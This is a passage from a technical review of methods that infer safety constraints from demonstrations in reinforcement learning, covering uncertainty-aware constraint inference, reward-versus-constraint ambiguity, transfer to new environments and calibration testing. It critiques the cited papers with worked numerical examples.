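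Disagreement about what is safe can be part of the constraint itself, as in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If 70% of people would judge a trajectory safe, a randomly chosen person's verdict has an entropy of 0.88 bits, which more data cannot reduce. The method's Beta distribution instead describes epistemic uncertainty about that percentage. As expert trajectories accumulate, this distribution should narrow, so that at the same confidence level the method can infer a looser constraint that is still at least as strict as the true one.

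### Uncertainty-aware constraint inference

Xu and Liu designed uncertainty-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning (UAICRL, 2024) to handle both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random transitions, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the constraint network's lack of data. Like VICRL, UAICRL alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint.

The policy step deals with random transitions. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning limits the average total cost. UAICRL learns the whole distribution of the discounted total cost $Z(s)$ from each state, described by 64 quantiles in the robot experiments. The learning rule is

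$$Z(s) \overset{d}{=} C(s,A) + \gamma Z(S'),$$

where $C(s,A)$ is the cost of the next action, $S'$ is the random next state and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The policy must then keep the conditional value at risk (CVaR) below the limit. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose one plan costs 1 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise, while another always costs 0.05. Their average costs are equal, but at $\alpha = 0.25$ the CVaR is 0.20 for the plan with rare accidents and 0.05 for the steady one.

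Xu and Liu used 0.25 for two of their five robots and 0.95 for the other three. Under their formula, 0.95 means averaging over the worst 95% of runs, which is hardly more cautious than taking the ordinary mean. If the program uses the opposite convention, 0.95 means averaging over only the worst 5%.

They also give a proof that the entropy of $Z$ captures the environment's randomness, but the proof replaces the random next state with an average over next states. If a robot has a 10% chance of slipping into a cell that costs 1, the averaged equation gives a cost of exactly 0.1, whereas the real cost is either 0 or 1. The quantile method used in the experiments does not make this substitution, so the problem affects only the proof.

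The inference step deals with lack of data. Each dropout pattern of the constraint network counts as one draw $\omega_m$. For a trajectory $\bar\tau$ unlike the training data, Xu and Liu estimate epistemic uncertainty as

$$I \approx H\big[p(y\mid\bar\tau,\mathcal D)\big] - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p(y\mid\bar\tau,\omega_m)\big],$$

where $y$ now says whether the trajectory is feasible. They first propose to subtract this quantity, times a weight $\eta$, from the usual training objective. They then drop the total entropy on the grounds that it is independent of $\omega$, which leaves

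$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big\{L(\omega_m) + \eta\,H\big[p(y\mid\bar\tau,\omega_m)\big]\Big\} .$$

Here $L$ measures how well the network separates the expert's trajectories from the policy's. To reduce the total entropy in another way, the method adds artificial trajectories to the training data.

A flow-based generator produces these trajectories. It assigns an amount of flow to each action, and training balances the flow into each state against the flow out of it. To generate a trajectory, it starts at an initial state and repeatedly picks an action, favouring those with more flow. Xu and Liu train one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on those of the current policy. Each generator receives a reward of 1 for finishing in the final state of a trajectory it was trained on and 0 otherwise. UAICRL then labels the expert generator's trajectories feasible and the policy generator's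 infeasible, and adds both to the data for the next constraint update.

### Results from 2024

Xu and Liu tested UAICRL on three 7-by-7 grids, five simulated robots and the highway simulation from the earlier benchmark. In the grid results below, a random action replaced the chosen one 1% of the time. The robots' movements included Gaussian noise of scale 0.1, and the robot figures are averages over four random seeds. "Anwar" is the method of Anwar and colleagues, which learns a single constraint. Violations are the share of runs that broke the true constraint, and rewards include only those earned before a violation.

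| Task | Violations, UAICRL | Violations, VICRL | Violations, Anwar | Reward, UAICRL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, Anwar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 13% | 35% | 53% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Grid 2 | 9% | 33% | 33% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Grid 3 | 34% | 45% | 63% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Half-cheetah | 7% | 57% | 67% | 1,714 | 615 | 343 |
| Ant | 42% | 37% | 52% | 1,314 | 642 | 965 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 400 | 92 | 167 |
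| Swimmer | 86% | 88% | 90% | 177 | 106 | 91 |
| Pendulum | 52% | 91% | 93% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

UAICRL earned more reward than the other two methods on every task and broke the constraint less often on most of them. The exception was the ant, where VICRL had fewer violations and a baseline that subtracts a penalty from the reward had the fewest, at 29%. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for both UAICRL and VICRL on the ant. On the second grid, a plain classifier earned slightly more than UAICRL (0.72) but broke the constraint in 19% of runs. In the highway task with a speed limit, UAICRL earned the most, while the reward-penalty baseline had the fewest violations.

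Random transitions can explain only a small part of the violations on the grids. Xu and Liu repeated the grid tests with random actions occurring only 0.1% of the time, so a ten-step run had about a 1% chance of including a random action. On the third grid, UAICRL still broke the constraint in 38% of runs, VICRL in 53% and the method of Anwar and colleagues in 73%. Nearly all of those violations must come from a wrong constraint or a badly trained policy.

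Two ablations tested the method without the risk measure and without the generated trajectories. Each version still beat the baselines in most robot tasks. Removing the generated trajectories made performance clearly worse on the half-cheetah, ant and walker, but left it about the same on the swimmer and pendulum. Xu and Liu explain that the swimmer and pendulum have fewer state variables, so the same number of demonstrations covers more of the possible states. The generated trajectories therefore probably contributed little to the drop in violations on the pendulum, from VICRL's 91% to 52%.

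The clearest evidence for the risk measure comes from a test in which the policies were given the true constraint, so inference played no part. Limiting CVaR led to fewer violations than limiting the average cost in most cases, though it sometimes made the policy too cautious to earn much reward. On a grid, the risk-aware policy stayed farther from forbidden cells. This could also help inference, because a learner that shares the expert's safety margin is less likely to mark the cells within that margin as forbidden.

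### Generated trajectories and missing data

According to Xu and Liu, the generated trajectories significantly reduce the effect of epistemic uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues repeat this claim in their survey. But no new information about the constraint enters the process. Let $G$ be the generated trajectories. Once the demonstrations and the dynamics are known, $G$ depends only on the program and its random numbers, which have nothing to do with what the expert was forbidden to do. Therefore

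$$p(C\mid\mathcal D, G) = p(C\mid\mathcal D).$$

Exact Bayesian inference would leave the posterior unchanged. If the posterior narrows, that is because the method treats $G$ as further demonstrations. In the three-route example with a prior of 0.1, a generator that added fifteen copied trips through B to the original five would raise the probability that C is forbidden from 0.31 to 0.97, even though the expert had provided no new demonstrations.

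The labels can also be wrong. The expert generator's reward depends only on where a trajectory ends. On the nine-cell grid, the direct route through x ends at G, as the expert's detour does, so it would earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't keep the generator away from x, though training on the expert's own steps may. A generated path through b would also get the label "feasible". Treating that path as a real demonstration under a hard constraint would lower the probability that b is forbidden from 0.5 to zero.

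Leaving out the total entropy causes a different problem, because it changes the training objective. The total entropy averages over all the draws, so it doesn't depend on any single draw $\omega_m$, but it does depend on the trained weights from which dropout makes the draws. Suppose half the draws give an unfamiliar trajectory a feasibility of 0.01 and half give 0.99. The remaining term favours higher entropy within each draw, which pushes them all towards 0.5. As they approach 0.5, the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.92 bits to zero, while the total stays at 1 bit. The learner still can't tell whether the trajectory is allowed, but the estimate now attributes all of that uncertainty to randomness instead of lack of data.

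The entropy term causes a problem even when the draws already agree. If they all give 0.01, the mutual information is zero, so the original penalty would not move them. The shortened objective still rewards moving them to 0.5, because that raises the total entropy from 0.08 bits to 1. If the demonstrations have no bearing on a trajectory, the fit term $L$ does not counteract this, so even a small weight $\eta$ could move the draws to 0.5. How much this matters in a real network is unknown, because neither ablation removes only the entropy term, and Xu and Liu do not report the mutual information before and after adding trajectories.

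Keeping the full mutual information would not solve the problem, because mutual information is zero whenever the draws agree, even if they are all wrong. The dropout estimate is also a doubtful measure. Charpentier and colleagues point out that dropout's uncertainty provably need not shrink as data accumulate, so a change in it may have little to do with how much the learner has found out.

In UAICRL's defence, the generator adds an assumption about similarity, and learning is impossible without one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, note that a learner usually has at most one observation at any given point, so it has to assume that nearby points are informative. The generator assumes that routes are probably allowed if they resemble the expert's and end in the same place. This counteracts the tendency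 to forbid everything unvisited. Xu and Liu's maps of the inferred constraints fit this account. The method of Anwar and colleagues marked extra cells as forbidden, while UAICRL, which had generated a plausible route absent from the expert data, did not. (The maps compare complete methods, so UAICRL's other changes may have contributed.)

This defence justifies using the generator but not the description of what it does. The assumption may well make the inferred constraint more accurate, and the half-cheetah results suggest it did. But it acts as a prior, like the wet-floor link discussed earlier, and an analyst can test it the same way, by checking generated routes against known rules in other tasks. Counting the generated trajectories as full demonstrations hides how much of the confidence in the posterior comes from the assumption. An analyst could give these trajectories less weight in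 the likelihood and report how the posterior changes with that weight.

### Whether learned estimates can separate the two

UAICRL's difficulties partly reflect a general problem. Bengs and colleagues study networks that output a distribution over probabilities, as VICRL does with its Beta distributions, and are trained by minimising a loss on observed outcomes. They prove that minimising the average prediction loss alone makes the network completely certain, however few the observations. Adding a penalty for moving away from a prior prevents this, but the penalty's weight then determines how uncertain the network appears. If the weight is too small, the distribution collapses to a point. If it is too large, the distribution never settles on the truth, because the prior counts again with every observation.

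In the paper's simulation of a fair coin, the learned distribution had an entropy of 4.87 bits after 100,000 tosses with a weight of 10, and 1.58 bits with a weight of 0.1. The simulation divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, so a uniform distribution has 9.97 bits. Exact Bayesian inference from a flat prior would give about 2.7 bits. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the learned entropies were almost the same, although the exact answer drops to about 1.5 bits. The simulated distributions narrowed with more tosses, at the rate expected if the prior counted once for the whole dataset. The simulation therefore supports the point about the weight but not the claim that too large a weight stops the distribution from converging.

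A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), extends the negative result to loss functions in general and finds no meaningful one that would make a learner represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. These results do not apply to ordinary Bayesian inference, which computes the posterior from a stated prior and likelihood, but they do count against treating the width of a trained Beta distribution as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They are also hard to reconcile with the assessment by Charpentier and colleagues, who had rated networks of this type as the only one of four approaches whose uncertainty shrinks properly with more data.

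Experiments also show the two estimates moving together when they shouldn't. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard datasets. The true randomness of the labels stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data were added. Too little data makes it hard to estimate how random the outcomes are, so a lack of data affects both estimates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two estimates reached 0.91 for one Bayesian neural network.

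A high correlation does not prove failure, however, because the two kinds of uncertainty may really be high in the same places. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known priors with known noise, so they could calculate the correct posterior for every input. The correct aleatoric uncertainty and posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42.

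They then compared the estimates from 17 methods with the correct values. Rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty was harder to estimate. Two methods built on Gaussian processes did best. For networks with dropout, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.50. That is 0.08 above the correct correlation if epistemic uncertainty means the posterior variance, but 0.24 above it if epistemic uncertainty also includes the error of the network's own prediction. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, by the variance definition, methods mix the two kinds of uncertainty less than earlier work suggested. Their tests cover only predicting continuous quantities from tabular data, so they provide little direct evidence about classifying trajectories as allowed or forbidden.

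Prediction error matters for constraints because a posterior can be confident and wrong. In the safety-margin example, a demonstrator avoids a permitted cell beside a cliff, and the posterior gives a 0.99 probability that the cell is forbidden, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. All 17 methods tracked the spread of the correct posterior better than the expected error of their own predictions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also proposes a separate term for bias.

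Different data may make it easier to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to estimate epistemic uncertainty from prediction errors and another to estimate aleatoric uncertainty from lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, and the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between annotators. A constraint learner could use a similar approach if several people judged each trajectory. Demonstrations alone don't include such judgements, and the amount of disagreement between people can't be inferred from one expert's behaviour.

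In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to measure. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty an unlimited supply of new data would remove, and show that this estimate can be far off. They instead start from a decision and its losses, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is how much one expects that loss to fall after collecting particular data.

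For undemonstrated states, how much new data reduces uncertainty depends heavily on which data it is. In the three-route example with a prior of 0.1, the entropy for cell D is 0.47 bits, all of it epistemic. More demonstrations of the same task would remove none of it, but one demonstration of a task whose best route crosses D, or one question to whoever made the rule, could remove most of it.

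## When the reward is unknown too

In the three-route example, avoiding A was strong evidence of a rule because the learner knew that the demonstrator valued A's route highly. Suppose instead that the weight of A's route is equally likely to be 6 or 0.3. A has a 0.5 prior probability of being forbidden, C is known to be allowed, and the demonstrator goes through B five times.

| A's status | Weight of A's route | Probability of taking B once | Probability of taking B five times | Posterior |
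|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 6 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Forbidden | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Allowed | 6 | 0.30 | 0.0024 | 0.004 |
| Allowed | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The probability that A is forbidden is 0.74, compared with 0.99 when the weight is known to be 6, because a demonstrator who dislikes A's route would mostly avoid it even without a rule. More demonstrations of the same task raise the probability slowly, since each trip that avoids A favours a rule over a dislike by just 4.3 to 4. It takes 54 such trips to reach 0.99.

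### A ridge in the joint posterior

If violations carry a finite penalty, the demonstrator maximises $r(s,a) - w\,c(s,a)$, the reward minus the weighted cost. Behaviour in a single task depends only on this difference. Adding any amount to the reward of a state-action pair and the same amount to its weighted cost therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. With independent priors, the joint posterior is

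$$p(r, wc \mid \mathcal D) \;\propto\; L(r - wc)\; p(r)\; p(wc),$$

where $L$ is the likelihood. On a plot with A's reward on one axis and A's penalty on the other, the likelihood is constant along diagonal lines. More demonstrations make the posterior narrower across these lines but never along them, which leaves a ridge. The prior alone determines where on the ridge the probability lies.

For example, suppose the learner expected A's route to have weight 6, but many demonstrations show that its net weight is 0.3. On the log scale, the gap is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. With Gaussian priors on the reward and the penalty (which allow negative penalties, for simplicity), the posterior means split this gap in proportion to the prior variances. If the prior standard deviation is 1 for the reward and 2 for the penalty, the penalty accounts for 2.4 of the gap and a lower reward for 0.6. Swapping the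 two standard deviations swaps the shares. In both cases the penalty's posterior standard deviation is 0.89, even if the learner can predict the demonstrator's behaviour in this task exactly.

A hard constraint lies at the far end of the ridge, where the penalty is infinite and no finite reward can reproduce its effect exactly. The demonstrator in the table would still take a permitted route of weight 0.3 about 7% of the time, so enough data can distinguish a rule against the route from this dislike of it. The data could not do so if the weight could be arbitrarily close to zero.

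Most ICRL methods avoid the problem by assuming the reward is known, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still does.

### Evidence that separates rules from dislikes

Several tasks with different rewards can help tell the two apart if the tasks share a constraint. Suppose we redraw the weight of A's route for each new task, again choosing 6 or 0.3 with equal probability. The table compares the posterior probability that A is forbidden when all the trips come from one task and when the task changes after every five trips.

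| Trips, all avoiding A | One task | New task every five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If A is allowed, A's route must have been unattractive in every task, a coincidence that becomes less plausible as the number of tasks grows. This argument assumes that the rewards are independent. If A is a muddy field that everyone dislikes, its route will be unattractive in every task, and the calculation will wrongly raise the probability that A is forbidden. A hierarchical model can represent such shared preferences, and *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) does this for rewards alone.

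Work on shared constraints often uses several tasks but still takes the rewards as known. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the learner knows the objective each demonstrator was minimising. Their method samples trajectories that achieve a lower value of that objective than the demonstrated ones, treats them as unsafe, and finds a forbidden region consistent with both the demonstrations and the unsafe trajectories. Without knowing the objective, the learner couldn't identify the trajectories to treat as unsafe.

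Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should never break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They report that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert did not do, and they use demonstrations of varied tasks to infer a narrower constraint. They take the reward as given, so the varied tasks help locate the constraint but don't test whether the learner can separate it from an unknown reward. Their method learns a single constraint rather than a distribution over constraints.

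*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops the assumption that rewards are known. Its method, CoCoRL, infers constraints with a guarantee of safety, which the paper proves ordinary reward inference cannot provide. The guarantee is possible without rewards because a rule-abiding expert behaves safely whatever their goal. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and two drivers with different goals follow policies with expected costs of 0.2 and 0.4. Choosing between their policies by coin toss has an expected cost of 0.3, so it is also safe. This reasoning identifies behaviour that is certainly safe, but it doesn't give the probability that a route nobody took is forbidden.

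Changes in the dynamics can also help. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that identifies a reward from several experts who share it but face sufficiently different transition probabilities. For a demonstrator with a finite penalty, this approach recovers the difference $r - wc$ more precisely but doesn't separate the reward from the cost.

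For a hard constraint, changed dynamics are more useful because they can make the permitted options much worse. Suppose a flood slows the routes through B and C, dividing their weights by 100, and leaves A's route unchanged. A demonstrator who merely disliked A's route, at weight 0.3, would now take it 88% of the time. After the original five trips, a single trip that still avoids A raises the probability of a rule from 0.74 to 0.96.

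Structural assumptions can take the place of such data. Scobee and Sastry fix the reward and allow only hard constraints. One can also assume that the reward varies smoothly across the map, so that a sharp drop of the same size in several neighbouring cells is more likely to come from a constraint than from the reward. The demonstrations can't confirm such an assumption if either the reward or a constraint could have produced the drop.

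### Goals and constraints for each segment

In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) infer both reward and constraints from a single demonstration. They make this possible by restricting both to simple forms. Their method, CBN-IRL, divides the demonstration into segments, each with its own subgoal and constraints. One of their tasks is to pass a clamp along a pipe without touching it.

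The reward in a segment is 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The constraints keep chosen features, such as distance from an obstacle, within a fixed margin of their average value in that segment. The model removes any transition that would break an active constraint and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Its likelihood is the Q-value softmax, computed for the segment's subgoal and constraints.

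The number of segments is unknown, so CBN-IRL uses a Dirichlet process prior, which allows any number. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward-only method it extends, uses the same prior. Each step of the demonstration joins an existing segment with probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\eta$. If $\eta = 1$ and the other nine steps are split into segments of six and three, the step has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the larger segment, 0.3 of joining the smaller one and 0.1 of starting a new one.

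Computation uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws some of the unknowns while holding the others fixed:

1. For each step of the demonstration, draw a segment, given the current subgoals and constraints.
2. For each segment, draw a subgoal and constraints together, given the steps assigned to it. Candidate subgoals come from the states in the segment.
3. Repeat, and keep the draws.

To avoid planning at every draw, the program computes the Q-values for the possible subgoals and a list of possible constraints beforehand, then uses the closest match.

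The ambiguity between reward and constraint takes a different form here, because a clamp's curved path could be explained either by a string of subgoals along the curve or by one distant subgoal with a constraint to stay near the pipe. The Dirichlet process prior discourages extra segments, so it favours the constraint when one constraint can replace several subgoals. The choice between these explanations affects planning for a new pipe. Park and colleagues learned from a demonstration on a straight pipe and planned for one with several bends, where the clamp must stay aligned with a shape that the demonstration never included. In 2019 they reported that CBN-IRL outperformed other reward-inference methods in simulated navigation and manipulation, and demonstrated it on a robot arm.

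CBN-IRL draws samples from an approximate joint posterior but returns a point estimate, the most frequent values among the samples. A user could keep all the samples, but they would leave out several kinds of uncertainty. The program calculates each constraint's centre from the data, and the researchers tune the margin by hand. For each segment, the program can only accept all the candidate constraints or none, so a feature that stayed constant by coincidence is accepted or rejected along with the real constraints.

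The formula printed for step 2 also adds the likelihoods of the steps in a segment, but Bayes' rule multiplies them when the steps are independent. Suppose each of ten steps has probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.3 under another. Multiplying gives odds of about 59,000 to 1, while adding gives 3 to 1. The formula may be a misprint, but a program that used it would produce samples far more spread out than the posterior.

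### Soft constraints as a residual penalty

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) study when people will break a rule, such as exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. They take a known reward for the unconstrained task and learn a residual penalty to subtract from it. The penalty is a weighted sum of features, which can represent states, actions or properties such as a cell's colour.

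Training uses maximum causal entropy. Much as in VICRL, each update raises the penalty on features that the modelled demonstrator encounters more often than the real demonstrators do, and lowers it on the others. Because the known reward stays fixed, the penalty is automatically on the same scale as the reward. In the grid experiments, each step subtracted 4 from the reward (about 5.7 if diagonal), reaching the goal added 10, and each violation subtracted 50.

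The result is a point estimate, the penalties that maximise the likelihood. As in PBICRL, if no demonstration breaks a rule, no finite penalty for that rule maximises the likelihood.

Glazier and colleagues then convert the penalties into probabilities that a state, action or feature is constrained. They use a logistic distribution to compare the size of each penalty with the spread of the learned rewards, and suggest using the result to judge confidence in a constraint. But a small penalty that hundreds of demonstrations clearly reveal could get a lower probability than a large one inferred from a few, because the size of a penalty doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for it. The conversion also uses no prior probability that a constraint exists, so its output isn't a Bayesian posterior.

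The method also doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the reward. If the supplied reward gives A's route a weight of 6 but the demonstrator's true weight is 0.3, the fitted penalty approaches 3.0 on the log scale as demonstrations accumulate. The program would report a soft constraint even though no rule exists. The learned penalties are still useful for predicting what this demonstrator will do in the same task.

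### Absorbing the constraint into the reward

If behaviour depends only on $r - wc$, a separate constraint may be unnecessary. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the usual training problem, which Kim and colleagues write as a game:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c).$$

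Here $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The reward $r$ is known. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, $\lambda$ is redundant because it only rescales the cost. The learner can then drop $\lambda$ and fit the weighted cost directly by reward inference.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the five simulated robots in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five random seeds and five million training steps. They mainly compared it with MECL, the benchmark method that learns a single constraint with a multiplier. They calculated four summary statistics across the robots, with 95% confidence intervals. Their basic version had significantly fewer violations than MECL on three of the four statistics. Their improved version did too, and it earned significantly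 more reward before a violation on all four. Most of the improvement came from a term that discouraged assigning costs to the expert's own behaviour.

When 20% of the half-cheetah demonstrations violated the constraint, the improved version earned significantly more reward than MECL. At 50% and 80%, the difference in reward was not significant. Both methods almost never violated the constraint in any of the three cases.

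The methods compared also used different algorithms to train policies. Hugessen and colleagues tried to run MECL's approach with their own policy algorithm, but none of six combinations of learning rates worked well on all the robots. They therefore don't claim that reward inference is always better. They also left out VICRL, the benchmark's Bayesian method. Still, the experiments are good evidence that explicit multipliers are unnecessary for reproducing an expert's behaviour in the environment where it was demonstrated.

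### Moving to a new environment

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that a learned reward can include safety by penalising unsafe behaviour, but argues that transferring rewards to new tasks efficiently requires modelling safety explicitly. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested a similar claim about constraints by comparing ICRL, which learns a cost function, with inverse reward correction (IRC), which adds a learned correction to the known reward.

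Their theoretical comparison concerns how many samples each method needs to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bounds are

$$n_{\text{IRC}} \lesssim \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{ICRL}} \lesssim \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\sigma$ grows when the smallest gain from breaking the rule is tiny. The bound for ICRL has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at $\gamma = 0.7$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. ICRL has to estimate which actions would earn more than the expert's, since those are the ones that must break the rule.

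Yue and colleagues conclude that IRC needs fewer samples. Upper bounds alone can't establish this, because ICRL could need far fewer samples than its bound, and $\varepsilon$ measures errors in costs for ICRL but in reward corrections for IRC. The samples are also more informative than ordinary demonstrations, because the learner may pick any state, including one the expert would never reach, and ask what the expert would do there.

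A reward correction that keeps the learner safe in one environment can be too small when the rewards change, as with the penalty for the short route in the first section. A hard constraint still applies after such a change.

The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids with three random seeds. From the source to the target environments, the chance of a random action rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. IRC learned faster in the source environments, but its corrections led to constraint violations in the target environments. Policies trained with the transferred ICRL costs converged to zero cost and the expert's reward. A test on the half-cheetah, also with three seeds, showed the same pattern after the researchers multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the observations.

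In a further test, the constraint was soft, with a cost limit of 0.015, and only the goal's reward changed:

| Reward at the goal | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Cost function | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Learned costs can also fail to transfer if the constraint is soft and the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues give an example in which, ignoring discounting, the limit on expected cost is 0.8 and entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0.85. Both costs forbid the shortcut through that cell in the source environment. In the target environment, a move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, so the true expected cost falls to 0.9 and the learned one to 0.765. The learner therefore takes the shortcut, even though its true expected cost is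 still above the limit.

These results don't directly contradict those of Hugessen and colleagues, who ran no transfer tests. They argue that their method loses nothing in transfer, because a learner can use the fitted function as a cost in a new task and find a new multiplier there. Yue and colleagues instead carried the correction over as a fixed penalty. Their experiments are good evidence against doing that, but they don't test the approach Hugessen and colleagues recommend. Both comparisons also assume a known reward, so they don't show how well either method would work if the learner had to infer the reward too.

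A posterior over the penalty weight could at least show the risk of transferring a fixed penalty. In the three-route example, suppose A is forbidden, its route has a known weight of 6, and the demonstrator goes through B five times. In a new task, A's route has weight 600 before the penalty, while the other weights stay the same. The penalty $\beta w$ must then exceed 5.3 to keep B more attractive than A. If $\beta w$ has a uniform prior between 0 and 10, the demonstrations raise the probability that it exceeds 5.3 from 0.47 to 0.62. With a uniform prior between 0 and 100, they raise it from 0.95 to 0.97. A single fitted penalty would not represent this uncertainty or its dependence on the prior.

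## Testing whether constraint probabilities are calibrated

If a method is calibrated, about 74% of the routes it gives a 0.74 probability of being forbidden are in fact forbidden. We can't check this on a single route, because it is either forbidden or not. Testing calibration therefore requires many environments whose true constraints the tester knows but the learner does not.

### States, costs and whole trajectories

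Let $\hat p_s$ be the reported probability that state $s$ is forbidden, and $z_s$ the true forbidden-state indicator. Calibration requires

$$P(z_s = 1 \mid \hat p_s = p) = p \quad \text{for every reported value } p ,$$

where the left-hand side is a frequency over many environments.

For methods that output a Beta distribution over feasibility, such as VICRL, calibration can be tested by treating 1 minus the mean feasibility as the probability that a state-action pair is forbidden. This is fairer than checking whether the interval between the distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles contains the true feasibility. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, a pair's true cost is either 1 or 0, so its true feasibility is also 0 or 1. The interval never includes either value, so even a good method would fail that check every time.

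For continuous quantities, such as a penalty weight or the total cost of a path, the usual measure is interval coverage. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of cases. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) measures coverage on 4,096 simulated cases using highest-density regions, which contain the most probable values, up to the stated share of the posterior. These regions would suit constraints because the posterior for a cell's penalty may have peaks near 0 and 10, and the region can then consist of two separate pieces. The tester also has to fix the units of cost, since doubling every cost and the limit leaves the constraint unchanged.

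Probabilities for whole trajectories are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the trajectories assigned a 0.2 probability of breaking the constraint do break it. Calibrated probabilities for individual states don't guarantee this. In the two-cell corridor from the first section, each cell's marginal probability was correct, but multiplying the marginals gave a blocked corridor some chance of being open.

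The same kind of test applies to bounds on a policy's losses. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) samples rewards from a posterior and calculates how much return the robot's policy would lose under each one, compared with the best policy for that reward. It uses a high quantile of these losses as the bound, with a margin for the finite number of samples. The margin doesn't cover errors in the posterior, so a tester would still have to count how often the true loss stays below the bound.

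### Scoring a set of forecasts

A reliability diagram groups states by their reported probability of being forbidden and plots the share of each group that is actually forbidden. For a calibrated method, the points lie close to the diagonal. If 60% of the states with a reported probability of 0.9 are forbidden, their point falls well below the diagonal.

Some scatter is due to chance. Among 100 independent states that are each forbidden with probability 0.2, the observed share is typically off by about 4 percentage points. But states in the same environment are rarely independent. If a room of 100 cells is either entirely forbidden or entirely allowed, it provides only one observation, and the tester needs 100 such environments for the same precision.

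Two scores summarise the quality of $n$ forecasts in a single number:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat p_i - z_i)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[z_i\log \hat p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big] .$$

Lower is better for both, and both are lowest on average when the reported probability equals the true one. Suppose 5% of remote states are forbidden, and a method reports the same probability for all of them:

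| Reported probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.0499 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.05 | infinite |

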